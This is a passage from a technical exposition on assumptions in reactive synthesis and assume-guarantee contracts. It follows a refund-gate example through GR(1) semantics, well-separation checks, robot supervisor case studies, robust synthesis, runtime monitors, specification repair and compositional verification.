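In every version of the computed assumption, verification eventually succeeds, so the assumption is false for impostors, just like the one chosen by hand. The counterstrategy methods also assume that verification comes, because they have to exclude the play in which a request is followed by no verification.

This can also harm honest customers, because an implication between assumptions and guarantees applies to a whole trace. A single gate serving all customers might have the specification "if everyone who is asked eventually passes, then everyone who requests eventually gets paid". One impostor makes the assumption false, and the specification then no longer requires the gate to make progress for anyone, including customers who have passed verification. Running a separate gate for each customer session limits the damage to the impostor's own session.

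A better remedy is to change the guarantee to the weaker progress rule □(req → ◇(run ∨ deny)), which needs no assumption. Since it also permits a gate that refuses everyone, the shop has to add a rule about when the gate may deny, and this rule determines what the gate has to assume. Suppose the identity service also sends a signal fail when a customer does not pass. The options are then:

| Progress rule | When the gate may deny | Assumption needed | Weakness |
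|---|---|---|---|
| □(req → ◇run) | Does not matter | Every customer asked eventually passes | False of impostors |
| □(req → ◇(run ∨ deny)) | After fail | The service eventually answers, with ver or fail | False during a permanent outage |
| □(req → ◇(run ∨ deny)) | After fail, or after k steps without an answer | None | Refuses honest customers who are slow |
| □(req → ◇(run ∨ deny)) | At any time | None | Allows a gate that refuses everyone |

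The assumption in the second row, □(ask → ◇(ver ∨ fail)), is much weaker than the original. It concerns only the service, with which the shop may have a contract, and not the honesty of customers. The third row removes the assumption, but the shop has to choose k.

Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah (2019), in *Synthesizing Approximate Implementations for Unrealizable Specifications*, derive a similar time limit from an assumption about the environment's input sequences. When a finite-state environment interacts with a finite-state system, its inputs eventually repeat in a cycle. They assume that the inputs up to the end of the first cycle have length k. In their example, an arbiter must not take a resource from a client that will release it later, but must take it from a client that never will. The arbiter cannot tell these clients apart unless it can rely on the bound, which implies that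 a client that has not released the resource for k steps never will. The arbiter can then safely withdraw the resource. The same bound would justify denying a refund after k steps of silence. Real customers do not behave so regularly, and someone who reads a verification email the next morning would break the bound.

### Assumptions that an environment can fulfil

*Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* requires that, for any formula used as an environment assumption, some environment strategy fulfils it whatever the component does. Without such a strategy, the set of possible environments would be empty, and every component would trivially succeed.

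Chatterjee and colleagues impose the same condition, and the refund gate shows why it is needed. If the specifier assumed that the gate eventually denies something, both original refund rules would become realizable at once, because a gate that never denies anything would make the assumption false and would then not have to satisfy the rules.

Checking the condition is a synthesis problem with the roles swapped, where the environment must satisfy the assumption whatever the component does. For LTL, this problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, like ordinary synthesis. The assumption □(ask → ◇ver) meets the condition because an environment can answer each question with ver in the next step. But an actual customer may still violate the assumption, since the condition requires only that some environment can satisfy it.

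A component that satisfies the implication "assumption → guarantee" on every trace also succeeds against every environment that is certain to fulfil the assumption, but the converse can fail. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* proves that a component of one kind exists exactly when a component of the other kind does. Synthesis tools can therefore work with the implication, as long as they start from an assumption that an environment can fulfil.

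### Winning by breaking the assumption

In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem and colleagues list four goals for a synthesized component. "Be Correct" means the component must meet its guarantees whenever the environment meets the assumptions. "Don't be Lazy" means it should meet the guarantees as well as possible even when the assumptions fail (see the next section). "Never Give Up" applies when no component can enforce the guarantees against every environment. The component should still try to meet them, since the actual environment may not be the worst case. For example, a refund gate should keep querying a service during an outage in case it recovers. "Cooperate" means the component should let the environment fulfil the assumptions, or help it do so.

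Ordinary synthesis aims only at the first goal, and none of the eleven approaches that Bloem and colleagues compare achieves all four. Their example of a component that does not cooperate has one input, request, and one output, grant. The specification makes two assumptions:

- Requests arrive infinitely often.
- After a request, no new request arrives until there has been a grant.

The guarantee is that a grant follows one step after every request. A component that never grants anything is still formally correct. After the first request, the environment either sends another, which breaks the second assumption, or never does, which breaks the first. Since an assumption fails in both cases, the implication from assumptions to guarantee is true.

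GR(1) synthesis excludes this component. As the previous section explained, a GR(1) component must obey its safety rules for as long as the environment has obeyed its safety assumptions. Here the missing grant violates a safety rule before the environment has violated anything. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* gives another example of the difference. The environment must raise a signal q at least once every two rounds, but it may raise q only while the system's signal r is high. If the system breaks its own rules and keeps r low for two rounds, the environment cannot avoid breaking one of its assumptions. The specification is realizable under the ordinary reading of the implication only because the system can do this, and GR(1) synthesis reports it as unrealizable.

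This protection does not cover liveness guarantees. When Bloem and colleagues change the guarantee to "every request is eventually granted", the component that never grants is correct again, even under GR(1) rules. The component never breaks a safety rule, because no finite trace shows that a grant is missing.

Adding one realistic assumption exposes the refund gate to the same problem. The original specification lets ver arrive at any time, but a real identity service replies only to questions, so the specifier might assume that ver can arrive only in the step directly after ask. An environment can still fulfil both assumptions by answering every question with ver, so the minimum condition holds. But suppose an honest customer mistypes a code and the first question gets no ver. If the gate never asks again, ver can never arrive, so the assumption □(ask → ◇ver) is false and the gate no longer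 has to satisfy the progress rule. A gate that never pays strangers, asks each customer once and then waits forever is therefore a correct solution, even though it never pays an honest customer who mistypes the code.

The fairness condition from the 2008 algorithm avoids this. It requires that verification eventually succeed if the gate keeps asking while a refund is owed. If the gate stops asking, the condition holds trivially, so the gate still owes the refund. However, GR(1) does not allow the condition as an assumption, because no deterministic Büchi automaton can express it.

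### Checking whether a specification is well-separated

A specification is well-separated if the component cannot force the environment to break its assumptions. Maoz and Ringert showed how to check this with an ordinary GR(1) algorithm. The check keeps the assumptions, removes the component's initial and safety rules, and replaces its liveness guarantee with "false", so the component can win the resulting game only by forcing the environment to break an assumption. The specification is not well-separated if the component can win from at least one position reachable under the environment's initial and safety assumptions.

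The check distinguishes two cases. In the first, the component can force a violation of the assumption from the start, whatever the environment does, as in the request-and-grant example. In the second, it can do so only from some later position, as with the refund gate after a mistyped code. The minimum condition of *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* excludes only the first case, because in the second an environment can still prevent the violation by avoiding every such position.

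Another approach is to forbid such strategies during synthesis. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019) requires that at every point in a play, the environment can still fulfil its liveness assumptions. It characterises the winning states under this requirement with a fixed-point formula, as in ordinary GR(1) synthesis. The gate that asks only once does not meet the requirement, because after one failed attempt the environment can no longer verify the customer.

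### Robot supervisors that stop trying

Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, found the same problem in controllers for robots. Their tool uses GR(1) synthesis to build supervisors. A supervisor activates one of the robot's capabilities at a time, such as moving or grasping, and then learns whether it completed or failed. An adversarial environment could report failure every time, so the specification needs some rule about retries. The study compares two ways of writing it:

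- "Fair-Outcome" is an assumption about the environment, intended to mean that repeated attempts eventually succeed.
- "System-Goal" is a guarantee that, infinitely often, either the robot reaches its goal or an attempt fails. It needs no assumption that attempts succeed.

System-Goal resembles the refund rule with run ∨ deny, because an unsuccessful outcome also satisfies it. It guarantees that the robot reaches its goal if only finitely many attempts fail, but the robot may never reach it if failures continue forever.

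Fair-Outcome is difficult to write in GR(1). The direct version is □◇(active → ○completed) for each capability that can fail. This formula is true whenever the capability is inactive infinitely often. In several of the models, the supervisor must log each failure before it retries, and the capability is inactive during logging. The environment can therefore make every attempt fail without violating the assumption, so the specification may be unrealizable.

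The natural repair is to add a memory bit, pending, which becomes true when the supervisor activates a capability and false when the capability completes. The assumption becomes □◇(pending → ○completed), and logging no longer interrupts it. But only an active capability can complete, so a supervisor that stops retrying after a failure leaves pending true forever. This makes the assumption impossible to fulfil, so the supervisor no longer has to reach the goal.

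The study's four domains are a coffee machine, a river-crossing puzzle, a simulated robot that delivers groceries, and a quadcopter. The coffee machine and the delivery robot each have two versions, which makes six comparisons. Nothing can fail in the simpler version of the coffee machine, so it is not in the table.

| Domain | Fair-Outcome | Fair-Outcome with pending bit | System-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
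| Coffee machine with failures | Usable controller | Usable controller | Usable controller |
| River crossing | Unrealizable | Usable controller | Usable controller |
| Delivery without doors | Unrealizable | Realizable, goal unreachable | Usable controller |
| Delivery with doors | Unrealizable | Realizable, goal unreachable | Usable controller |
| Quadcopter | Usable controller | Realizable, goal unreachable | Usable controller |

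Conner and colleagues also compared two Boolean encodings of the capabilities. The choice of encoding mainly affected how much computation synthesis required. The two Fair-Outcome results for delivery with doors come from only one encoding. System-Goal without the pending bit was the only formulation that gave usable controllers within the time limits in all six comparisons under both encodings.

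For delivery without doors, they synthesized 44 controllers with the pending bit, using both encodings and 22 variable declaration orders. All 44 could enter a cycle from which the goal was unreachable. In one controller, this cycle has three states, and the supervisor repeatedly activates "place item" without ever moving the robot. The synthesis algorithm correctly accepted this controller, because every infinite run inside the cycle violates the assumption about moving.

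None of the synthesis statistics clearly indicated a problem. Peak memory use, measured in decision-diagram nodes, was within 6% of that for System-Goal. Synthesis took 1.4 to 2 times as long, but that could have many causes.

The tool finds these cycles by auditing the finished controller as a graph. It first looks for deadlocks and for steps in which a capability reports no outcome or an unexpected one. It then groups the states into strongly connected components, which are sets of states that can all reach one another. It reports every component in which the controller can run forever but from which it cannot reach a cycle containing the goal. The audit's running time grows linearly with the size of the graph. If the audit confirms a defect, the tool does not generate an executable controller.

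A controller that passes always has some path to the goal, but it could stay forever in a cycle without taking the exit. For the quadcopter, the goal was "finished or failed", so passing means only that the program can still end, possibly by aborting the mission. The team flew the quadcopter more than a dozen times with System-Goal controllers. When position tracking dropped out during a flight, the supervisor logged the failure and landed the quadcopter.

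The results of the well-separation check and the audit did not always match. Every controller with an unreachable goal came from a specification that was not well-separated, but several other specifications that were not well-separated gave usable controllers. Some of the check's findings were artefacts. For the delivery robot, the check flagged even the System-Goal specifications because of an assumption that the robot never carries two items at once. The supervisor has its own rule against grasping while carrying, but the check removes the supervisor's rules, so in the check's game the supervisor could grasp twice and violate the assumption. Conner and colleagues rewrote the assumption to constrain the next state instead of the current one. This change removed this finding in all seven specifications they tested and left the synthesized strategies unchanged. Two of the seven, which used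 Fair-Outcome with the pending bit, were still not well-separated for the original reason and still had unreachable goals.

Conner and colleagues also tried to repair Fair-Outcome by adding a guarantee that a pending capability is active infinitely often, which would require the supervisor to keep retrying. When they tested this on the coffee machine and on delivery without doors, the controllers did not change, because breaking the assumption frees the supervisor from all its liveness guarantees, including the new one. They suggest instead using safety rules about retrying, with an explicit way to abort, because a broken liveness assumption does not cancel a safety rule. For the refund gate, such a rule could require the gate to ask again or deny the refund in the step after each failed attempt.

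## When an assumption fails in operation

Once an assumption fails, a specification of the form "assumptions → guarantees" no longer limits the component. In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem and colleagues give a small example. A component serves two clients. It must answer each request, r₀ or r₁, with the matching grant in the same step, and it must never give both grants at once:

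□((r₀ → g₀) ∧ (r₁ → g₁) ∧ ¬(g₀ ∧ g₁))

These rules conflict when both requests arrive together, so the specifier assumes that this never happens: □¬(r₀ ∧ r₁).

Suppose the assumption fails once because both clients send requests in the same step. The implication is then true whatever follows, so at least three components are correct. The first copies each request to its grant and therefore gives both grants in that step. The second serves client 0, ignores client 1 for one step and then continues normally. The third turns both grants off permanently. Most people would want the second, but the synthesis algorithm treats all three as equally correct. In the synthesis game, every position after the violation is winning for the system. A tool that maps all these positions to a single state with both grants off returns the third component.

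### Keeping guarantees in force

Sometimes the specifier can delete the assumption, but this usually requires a small change to the guarantees. For example, if the grants may come later, as in □(r₀ → ◇g₀), the component can handle simultaneous requests by serving the clients in turn.

The strict semantics of GR(1) gives some protection without any change to the rules. Let ρₑ stand for the safety assumptions, ρₛ for the safety guarantees, and H for "at every step so far". Leaving out initial conditions, the component must satisfy

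□(Hρₑ → ρₛ) ∧ ((□ρₑ ∧ □◇p₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇pₘ) → (□◇q₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇qₙ))

The first half, which protected the refund gate's safety rule, stops applying once a safety assumption breaks. It therefore does not help the two clients, because their broken assumption is a safety assumption. After the first double request, the component has no obligations left.

A k-resilient component meets all its guarantees as long as at most k violations of safety assumptions occur between violation-free periods that are long enough for it to recover. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* describes a robot that must visit a goal region without hitting an obstacle, on the assumption that its position changes as commanded. The goal region is one cell away from the obstacle, so the robot can tolerate one wrong movement. Tolerating violations of one assumption may rule out tolerating violations of another, and the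 synthesis method lists the best available trade-offs for the specifier to choose from. The synthesis tool in *DCSYNTH* (2017) supports related definitions, which allow at most k violations in total or at most k in any period of b steps.

Recovery transitions are a less demanding alternative to k-resilience that engineers add to a finished component. Each transition specifies a reaction to a situation that the assumptions exclude, after which the component can still meet all its guarantees if the environment satisfies the assumptions again. The component's normal behaviour does not change. A k-resilient robot may take a wider route around an obstacle in case it makes a wrong movement, whereas recovery transitions can only help from wherever the original route has taken the robot.

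None of these methods helps when the guarantees contradict each other, as they do during a double request. Robust synthesis allows some guarantee violations but limits them. For safety properties, a natural measure compares the number of steps in which the component breaks a guarantee with the number in which the environment breaks an assumption. The component that ignores client 1 during a double request breaks a guarantee in one step for each step in which the environment breaks an assumption, and no component can do better. *Robustness-by-Construction Synthesis* (2022) uses a temporal logic with several degrees of truth, so that missing a condition in a single step counts as a minor violation. It aims to keep guarantee violations at most proportional to assumption violations.

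In *Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY*, Bloem, Gamauf and colleagues (2012) require only that finitely many violations of safety assumptions cause at most finitely many violations of safety guarantees. The component cannot detect which violation is the last, so it has to return to correct behaviour after each one.

| Remedy | After a safety assumption breaks | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|
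| Strict GR(1) semantics | No guarantee remains | Safety assumptions never break |
| k-resilience | All guarantees hold | At most k violations before each recovery period |
| Recovery transitions | All guarantees can still hold where a suitable reaction exists | The violation occurs in such a place, and the environment then behaves |
| Robust synthesis, proportional | Damage stays in proportion to the violation | The chosen measure reflects real harm |
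| Robust synthesis, finite | Only finitely many steps break a safety guarantee | The violations stop at some point, and liveness assumptions hold |

The component can also hand over to a person. In one method that Bloem and colleagues review, the controller compares the environment's behaviour with a counterstrategy. It alerts a human operator at least a set number of steps before a failure becomes possible, but not while the environment is deviating from the counterstrategy.

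### What a monitor can detect

A runtime monitor detects a broken safety assumption in the step that breaks it. For the assumption □¬(r₀ ∧ r₁), this is the step where both requests arrive. The monitor can never detect a broken liveness assumption such as □(ask → ◇(ver ∨ fail)), because the identity service might still answer in the next step.

A component therefore cannot wait for a liveness assumption to fail before switching to an emergency mode. Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues write in *Robustness in the Presence of Liveness* that the component must try to meet its guarantees under all circumstances, without knowing whether the assumptions hold. They count broken properties instead of steps of violation, because those steps can no longer be counted.

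Their example is a scheduler for five philosophers at a round table. Neighbours share a chopstick and cannot eat at the same time. The scheduler must eventually feed every hungry philosopher, and it assumes that everyone who eats is eventually full. Suppose one philosopher gets to eat and stays hungry for ever:

| Scheduler | Philosophers who starve |
|---|---|
| Feeds one at a time until full | 4 |
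| Feeds fixed pairs until both are full | 3 |
| Feeds two at a time and replaces each as soon as that one is full | 2 |

All three schedulers satisfy the original specification, but the one that the paper's synthesis tool produced let three philosophers starve. To rule out the worse schedulers, the specifier adds requirements such as "if all but one of the assumptions hold, all but two of the liveness guarantees must hold". Such requirements take the specification beyond GR(1), and the translation can make it exponentially larger. A refund gate that finishes with one customer before starting the next behaves like the first scheduler, because a single customer who never passes verification blocks everyone else.

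A monitor can detect the failure if the assumption includes a deadline. For example, "the service answers within 30 steps of each question" is a safety property that the monitor can check with a counter. If the service goes down, the monitor reports a violation when the counter runs out.

The deadline is a stronger assumption than the one it replaces, so it fails more often. A service that answers after 40 steps violates it but satisfies "eventually". As with the earlier three-step deadline, one late answer could also mean the gate no longer has to follow its rules, so treating the deadline as an event is safer. The gate starts a timer when it asks, and the timer sends a signal called late if no answer has come after 30 steps. The assumption becomes □(ask → ◇(ver ∨ fail ∨ late)), which depends only on the shop's own clock. When late arrives, the gate passes the case to a clerk or denies the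 refund, and the rule against paying unverified customers stays in force. If ver arrives afterwards, the gate can store it and pay when the agent proposes the refund again.

For some assumptions, nobody can justify a particular deadline. *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (Krishna, Mallik and Suman, 2026) proposes a monitor for this case that gives a score instead of a verdict. In one example, a cleaning robot must visit every room again and again, on the assumption that every door opens again and again. For each door, the monitor keeps a score w, which starts at 1, and a decay rate α between 0 and 1. When the door is open, the monitor resets w to 1 and multiplies α by a constant λ < 1. When the door is closed, it multiplies w by 1 − α. If the door stops opening, the score tends to 0. If the door keeps opening and the gaps stay below some fixed length, the score tends to 1, and the monitor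 does not need to be given that length.

The robot has a library of strategies, one for each set of doors that might keep opening. At each step it picks one at random, with probabilities based on the scores. Krishna and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the picks settle on the right strategy in the long run. In their benchmarks, this took at most a few hundred steps.

Under the update rule, the time the monitor takes to detect a failure grows exponentially with each opening. With α and λ both starting at ½, if a door has been open for 20 steps and then jams, its score takes about 1.5 million steps to fall to one half. A λ closer to 1 slows this growth but does not stop it. For a service with a long record of reliability, a monitor with a fixed deadline would detect an outage much sooner.

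The proof also requires a non-adversarial environment. In such an environment, the component's strategy does not affect which assumptions hold, as long as the strategy leaves the environment able to fulfil them all. A server with random faults may meet this condition, but an attacker who adapts to the gate's behaviour does not.

### Repairing the specification

In *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026) start from a specification and a trace that violates its assumptions. They look for a realizable specification whose weaker assumptions allow the trace and whose guarantees stay as strong as possible.

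The main example is an arbiter that gives two devices access to a shared bus. Its inputs are the requests r1 and r2 and a signal a, which is true while the bus is active. Its outputs are the grants g1 and g2.

| Role | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantees 1 and 2 | □(r1 → ◇g1), □(r2 → ◇g2) | Every request eventually gets a grant |
| Guarantee 3 | □(¬a → (¬g1 ∧ ¬g2)) | No grants while the bus is locked |
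| Guarantee 4 | □(¬g1 ∨ ¬g2) | Never both grants at once |
| Assumption | □a | The bus is always active |

In operation, the bus turns out to be locked in the first step. Deleting the assumption makes the specification unrealizable, because the environment could then lock the bus forever. An earlier repair method therefore also deleted guarantee 3. The resulting specification does not depend on *a*, so the arbiter may give grants while the bus is locked.

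Georgescu and colleagues point out that a locked bus need not stay locked. They weaken the assumption □a to □◇a, which means "the bus is active again and again", and keep every guarantee. The arbiter remembers open requests, gives no grants while the bus is locked, and serves the two devices in turn whenever the bus is active. Each request then waits for at most a few active steps, and under the assumption another active step always comes.

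They also suggest the assumption □((g1 ∨ g2) → a), under which the environment may lock the bus only while no device has a grant. This does not work on its own, because the environment could lock the bus forever, and an arbiter that obeys guarantee 3 would then never serve a waiting device.

Their algorithm searches for such repairs. It can add a condition to the "if" part of a rule, add an alternative to the "then" part, or replace "always" with "again and again". It first weakens only the violated assumptions. If none of the resulting specifications is realizable, it also weakens guarantees, using plays of the environment's counterstrategy to choose which ones. The baseline deletes the violated assumptions and then as few guarantees as possible.

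The evaluation has five small case studies, each with one specification and one violating trace:

| Case study | Variables | Guarantees the baseline deletes | Specifications the algorithm explores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbiter | 5 | 1 | 831 |
| Lift | 7 | 0 | 21 |
| Mine pump | 3 | 1 of 2 candidates | 4,571 |
| Traffic light, single | 4 | 1 | 12 |
| Traffic light, updated | 5 | 0 | 21 |

The algorithm returned one specification for each of the five cases, and Georgescu and colleagues rank each one above the baseline's result. They prefer stronger guarantees and, where the guarantees are equal, stronger assumptions. For the lift and the updated traffic light, the baseline also kept every guarantee, so the algorithm's specifications ranked higher only because their assumptions were stronger.

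Preferring stronger assumptions is unusual, since a component that assumes less works in more environments. The argument for it is that one trace is little evidence, and that an assumption weakened too far in the wrong direction may force the next repair to give up a guarantee. In the arbiter example, the algorithm's final specification contains □◇a but also assumes that the bus is locked only while there are no requests or grants. The first lock during a request would break this assumption, although an arbiter built from □◇a alone could handle it. An engineer can build the component from □◇a and keep the stronger version as the starting point for the next repair, because a component that is correct under a weak assumption is also correct under any stronger one.

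The mine pump repair is a more serious problem because it weakens the methane rule. The original rules require the pump to be on one step after high water and off one step after methane, because pumping in methane can cause an explosion. The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together, but in the trace they do. The paper's results table lists the repaired guarantees as equivalent to the originals, but the specification in its appendix lets the pump run in the step after methane if high water and methane are both present in that step, as long as the pump eventually stops.

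The repaired specification also assumes that high water and methane never occur together while the pump is on. If both appear, the component keeps the pump off, and either clears in the next step, then the water rule requires the pump to be on and the methane rule requires it to be off. The component can avoid this conflict only by turning the pump on as soon as both appear, which breaks the assumption and frees it from its remaining rules. Every component that satisfies this specification therefore starts the pump in explosive gas. The previous section described this strategy of winning by breaking an assumption, and a check for well-separation would be a sensible last step for any automatic repair.

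Georgescu and colleagues acknowledge that logic alone cannot determine which of two conflicting guarantees matters more, and illustrate this with the mine pump. They also report that the search is too slow at runtime, and suggest computing repairs in advance for failures that engineers expect. During an unexpected failure, the old component still controls the system, so it needs one of the earlier remedies whether or not a repair follows.

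A specifier can also decide in advance what a repair may change. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) divides a robot's safety assumptions into those about the effects of the robot's skills, which the repair process may modify, and "hard" assumptions, which it may not. Marking guarantees as hard would also be useful, for example the methane rule or the refund gate's rule against paying unverified customers.

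## Verifying a system from its components' contracts

The refund gate depends on an identity service, which is also software with a specification. If the service's developers prove that it answers every query, the shop no longer has to take the gate's assumption that it does so on trust. Combining this proof with the gate's own proof gives a proof about the two components together.

### Why verify in parts

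A model checker has to cover every combination of the components' states. With n components of K states each, there can be Kⁿ combinations, so ten components with 100 states each may have 10²⁰. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods* (Namjoshi and Trefler, 2010) describes this "state explosion" as the main limit on model checking in practice.

Working in parts also lets a company build one component itself and send the specification of another to a supplier, as Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli (2023) explain in *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*. If the two specifications together imply the system's requirement, the company knows before delivery that the parts will work together.

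The simplest proof rule has two premises. Suppose component M₁ ensures h whenever f holds, and component M₂ ensures g whenever h holds. Then M₁ and M₂ running together ensure g whenever f holds. The first component's guarantee h satisfies the second's assumption, and each premise can be proved by checking only one component. Finding a suitable h is often the hard part.

In the refund system, f could be "the database replies", h "the identity service answers" and g "the gate decides every request". The guarantee has to imply the assumption. If the gate assumes an answer within 30 steps but the service guarantees only an eventual answer, the assumption remains unproven, even if the service usually answers in time.

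### Contracts and their operations

A contract is a pair C = (A, G) of assumptions and guarantees. *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) defines a valid environment as one that satisfies A, and a valid implementation as one that satisfies A → G, the same implication as in synthesis. This implication is equivalent to G ∨ ¬A, which recurs in the formulas below.

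A contract C refines another contract C′ = (A′, G′), written C ≤ C′, if the following holds on every trace:

(A′ → A) ∧ ((G ∨ ¬A) → (G′ ∨ ¬A′))

The first part means that C accepts every environment that C′ accepts. The second means that every implementation of C also implements C′. A component built to C can therefore replace one built to C′. For example, the shop could switch to an identity service that answers within 30 steps instead of eventually. But if the new service also assumes that every customer has a smartphone, its contract does not refine the old one.

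Composition gives the contract of two connected components:

C ∥ C′ = ((A ∧ A′) ∨ (A ∧ ¬G) ∨ (A′ ∧ ¬G′), (G ∨ ¬A) ∧ (G′ ∨ ¬A′))

The guarantee on the right is that each component satisfies its own contract. The assumption on the left has three terms. A ∧ A′ covers the traces on which both assumptions hold, A ∧ ¬G covers those on which the first component breaks its contract, and A′ ∧ ¬G′ covers those on which the second does. Including the traces that break a contract makes the system's assumption as weak as possible, and it is harmless because correct implementations never produce them.

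These extra terms also discharge an assumption. If G implies A′, then A is enough, and the system no longer has to assume A′ separately. On any trace that satisfies A, either G holds, so A′ holds too and the trace satisfies the first term, or G fails and the trace satisfies the second.

The quotient answers the reverse question. Given a contract C for the whole system and a contract C′ for a component that already exists, it is the contract of the missing component:

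C / C′ = (A ∧ (¬A′ ∨ G′), (A′ ∧ G) ∨ ¬A ∨ (A′ ∧ ¬G′))

The missing component may assume the system's assumption A and that the existing component keeps its contract, written ¬A′ ∨ G′. It must ensure A′, which the existing component needs, and G, which the system needs. It has no obligation if A is false, or if the existing component fails to deliver G′ when A′ holds. Narter and colleagues rewrite the guarantee more readably as A → (A′ ∧ (G′ → G)). The quotient is the least demanding contract that completes the system.

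### The gate and the identity service

Three formulas describe the flow of answers through the refund system. The signals query and reply connect the identity service to its customer database.

| Name | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| D | □(query → ◇reply) | The database eventually replies to every query |
| S | □(ask → ◇(ver ∨ fail)) | The service eventually answers every question |
| P | □(req → ◇(run ∨ deny)) | The gate eventually pays or refuses every request |

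The service has the contract (D, S) and the gate has (S, P). The composition formula gives the assumption

(D ∧ S) ∨ (D ∧ ¬S) ∨ (S ∧ ¬P)

The first two terms together are D. The third covers only traces on which the gate breaks its contract, so we can drop it without losing anything useful. When D holds, the composed guarantee implies S, and S then implies P. S concerns only signals between the two components, so we can leave it out too. The pair then has the contract (D, P), meaning that if the database replies, every request gets a decision.

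The quotient recovers the service's contract from the other two. With (D, P) as the target and the gate's (S, P) as the existing component's contract, the guarantee simplifies to S ∨ ¬D, so the missing component must answer every question if the database replies. A service that always answers "fail" also meets this contract, and the gate could then refuse everyone. The quotient can't rule this out because the target allows it, and a quotient can't be stricter than its target requires.

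The rule against paying unverified customers needs no assumption, so its contract is (true, safety rule). There are two standard ways to combine it with the progress contract (S, P), and they treat an outage differently. Conjunction gives

(true, safety rule ∧ (S → P))

which is the separated form from the first section. Merging, which is meant for requirements that apply under joint assumptions, gives the assumption S and the guarantee "safety rule ∧ P", so the safety rule no longer binds the gate if the service stops answering.

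Some assumptions remain outside the pair:

| What the gate needs | What the service contributes | What remains outside |
|---|---|---|
| An answer to every question | It answers if its database replies | The database replies |
| ver only for the genuine customer | It sends ver only if the credentials match the record | The record is right, and nobody else has the credentials |
| Signals that arrive unchanged | Nothing | The network between them works |

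The last row is easy to miss because the formulas do not mention a network. Both contracts use the name ask, and composition treats it as one signal. If the network loses a message, the gate has sent ask but the service has not received it. A designer can model the network as a third component, whose contract will have its own assumptions.

### When each component relies on the other

The gate and the service exchange signals in both directions, but their contracts form a chain from the database to the service to the gate. Contracts can also be circular. The service might guarantee that it never sends an unrequested answer, provided that the gate never overlaps its questions, while the gate guarantees that it never overlaps them, provided that no unrequested answer arrives. *A Logical View of Composition* notes that cancelling two such assumptions against each other is unsound in general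 but sound for safety properties under additional conditions.

*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) gives an example with two small processes. One repeatedly copies d into c, and the other repeatedly copies c into d. Both variables start at 0. The first process guarantees that c is always 0 if d is always 0, and the second guarantees that d is always 0 if c is always 0. Together they keep both variables at 0.

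The argument relies on the order of events. Whichever process broke its guarantee first would do so before its own assumption had failed, which its contract forbids. Abadi and Lamport make this precise by reading a contract one step at a time. If the environment satisfies the assumption through step n, the component must satisfy the guarantee through step n + 1. So if both guarantees hold through step n, both hold through step n + 1, and by induction they hold for the whole trace. The composition formula above uses plain implication and does not include this argument. For the two processes, it yields a contract that guarantees only that both variables stay at 0 or neither does, and that assumes at least one of them does.

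The one-step gap is essential. Without it, both components could break their guarantees in the same step without violating their contracts, because each one's assumption would also be broken. *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness* (McMillan, 1999) requires every cycle of dependencies to contain at least one delay. The refund gate can read ver and pay in the same step, so a circular proof would need the delay to be on the service's side.

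Liveness properties allow no such argument. Suppose the gate promises to ask infinitely often if the service answers infinitely often, and the service promises to answer infinitely often if the gate asks infinitely often:

□◇answer → □◇ask

□◇ask → □◇answer

If neither ever sends anything, both promises hold, because the "if" part of each is false. But the desired conclusion, that both act infinitely often, is also false. Because these are liveness properties, there is no first moment at which one is violated. Abadi and Lamport call such failures "sins of omission". Their own two-process example fails in the same way when "always equals 0" is replaced with "eventually equals 1". Each process satisfies its contract by copying the other's variable, and both variables stay at 0 for ever.

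Filippidis and Murray (2015), in *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information*, give a version in which Alice promises to do *a* at some later time whenever she sees *b*, and Bob promises to do *b* at some later time whenever he sees *a*. Both keep their promises if neither ever acts. But if Bob must also do *b* once without waiting for *a*, Alice must respond, then Bob must respond to her, and the exchange never ends. A single first act would not help the gate and the service above, because each one's promise depends on the other acting infinitely often.

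Real systems contain liveness properties that depend on each other. McMillan studied a processor design that executes instructions out of order (Tomasulo's algorithm). An instruction's operands eventually arrive only if earlier instructions produce results, and an instruction produces a result only if its operands arrive. This circular dependency is harmless because a producing instruction always enters the machine at least one step before the instruction that consumes its result. To prove that operands arrive for instructions entering at step t, it is enough to assume that instructions that entered by step t − 1 produce results.

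His proof rule turns this into conditions that a model checker can test. For the processor, it left five subproblems with at most 20 state variables each, and the whole verification took 3.2 seconds on a 1990s desktop processor. The result holds for any number of registers and execution units, which checking a single complete design could not have shown. The rule correctly proves nothing for the silent gate and service, because the first step has no earlier step to rely on, so one component would have to guarantee an act without relying on the other.

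Circular rules are mainly a convenience, since Namjoshi and Trefler show that proofs in linear temporal logic translate easily between circular and non-circular rules. They also show that several circular rules in use at the time were incomplete, so some true statements, usually about liveness, could not be proved with them. The non-circular rule can prove every true statement, but only because h may describe the full behaviour of all the earlier components. Checking such an h may be as hard as checking the whole system.

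### Removing internal signals

The last step in the refund example was to drop S, because S involves only signals between the gate and the service. In larger systems, this step takes most of the effort. An environment cannot control signals it never touches, so an assumption about them is useless at the system's boundary. The formulas also grow with each operation, until they are too large for engineers or tools to handle.

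Pacti is an open-source tool that computes contract operations and expresses the results using only the inputs and outputs that remain visible. Incer, Badithela and colleagues introduced it in *Pacti* (2023) for contracts written as linear inequalities, and *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2024) describes its use in aerospace design. In October 2026, Narter and colleagues extended it to contracts in GR(1), the restricted form of temporal specification described in the section on synthesis.

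In one test system, each component in a chain receives a number, which it assumes to be between 0 and 100, and passes it on with an error of at most 0.5. With two components, the second one's assumption concerns an internal number. Pacti eliminates that number by replacing the assumption with a condition on the outside input, which must now lie between 0.5 and 99.5. With eight components, the permitted range is 3.5 to 96.5.

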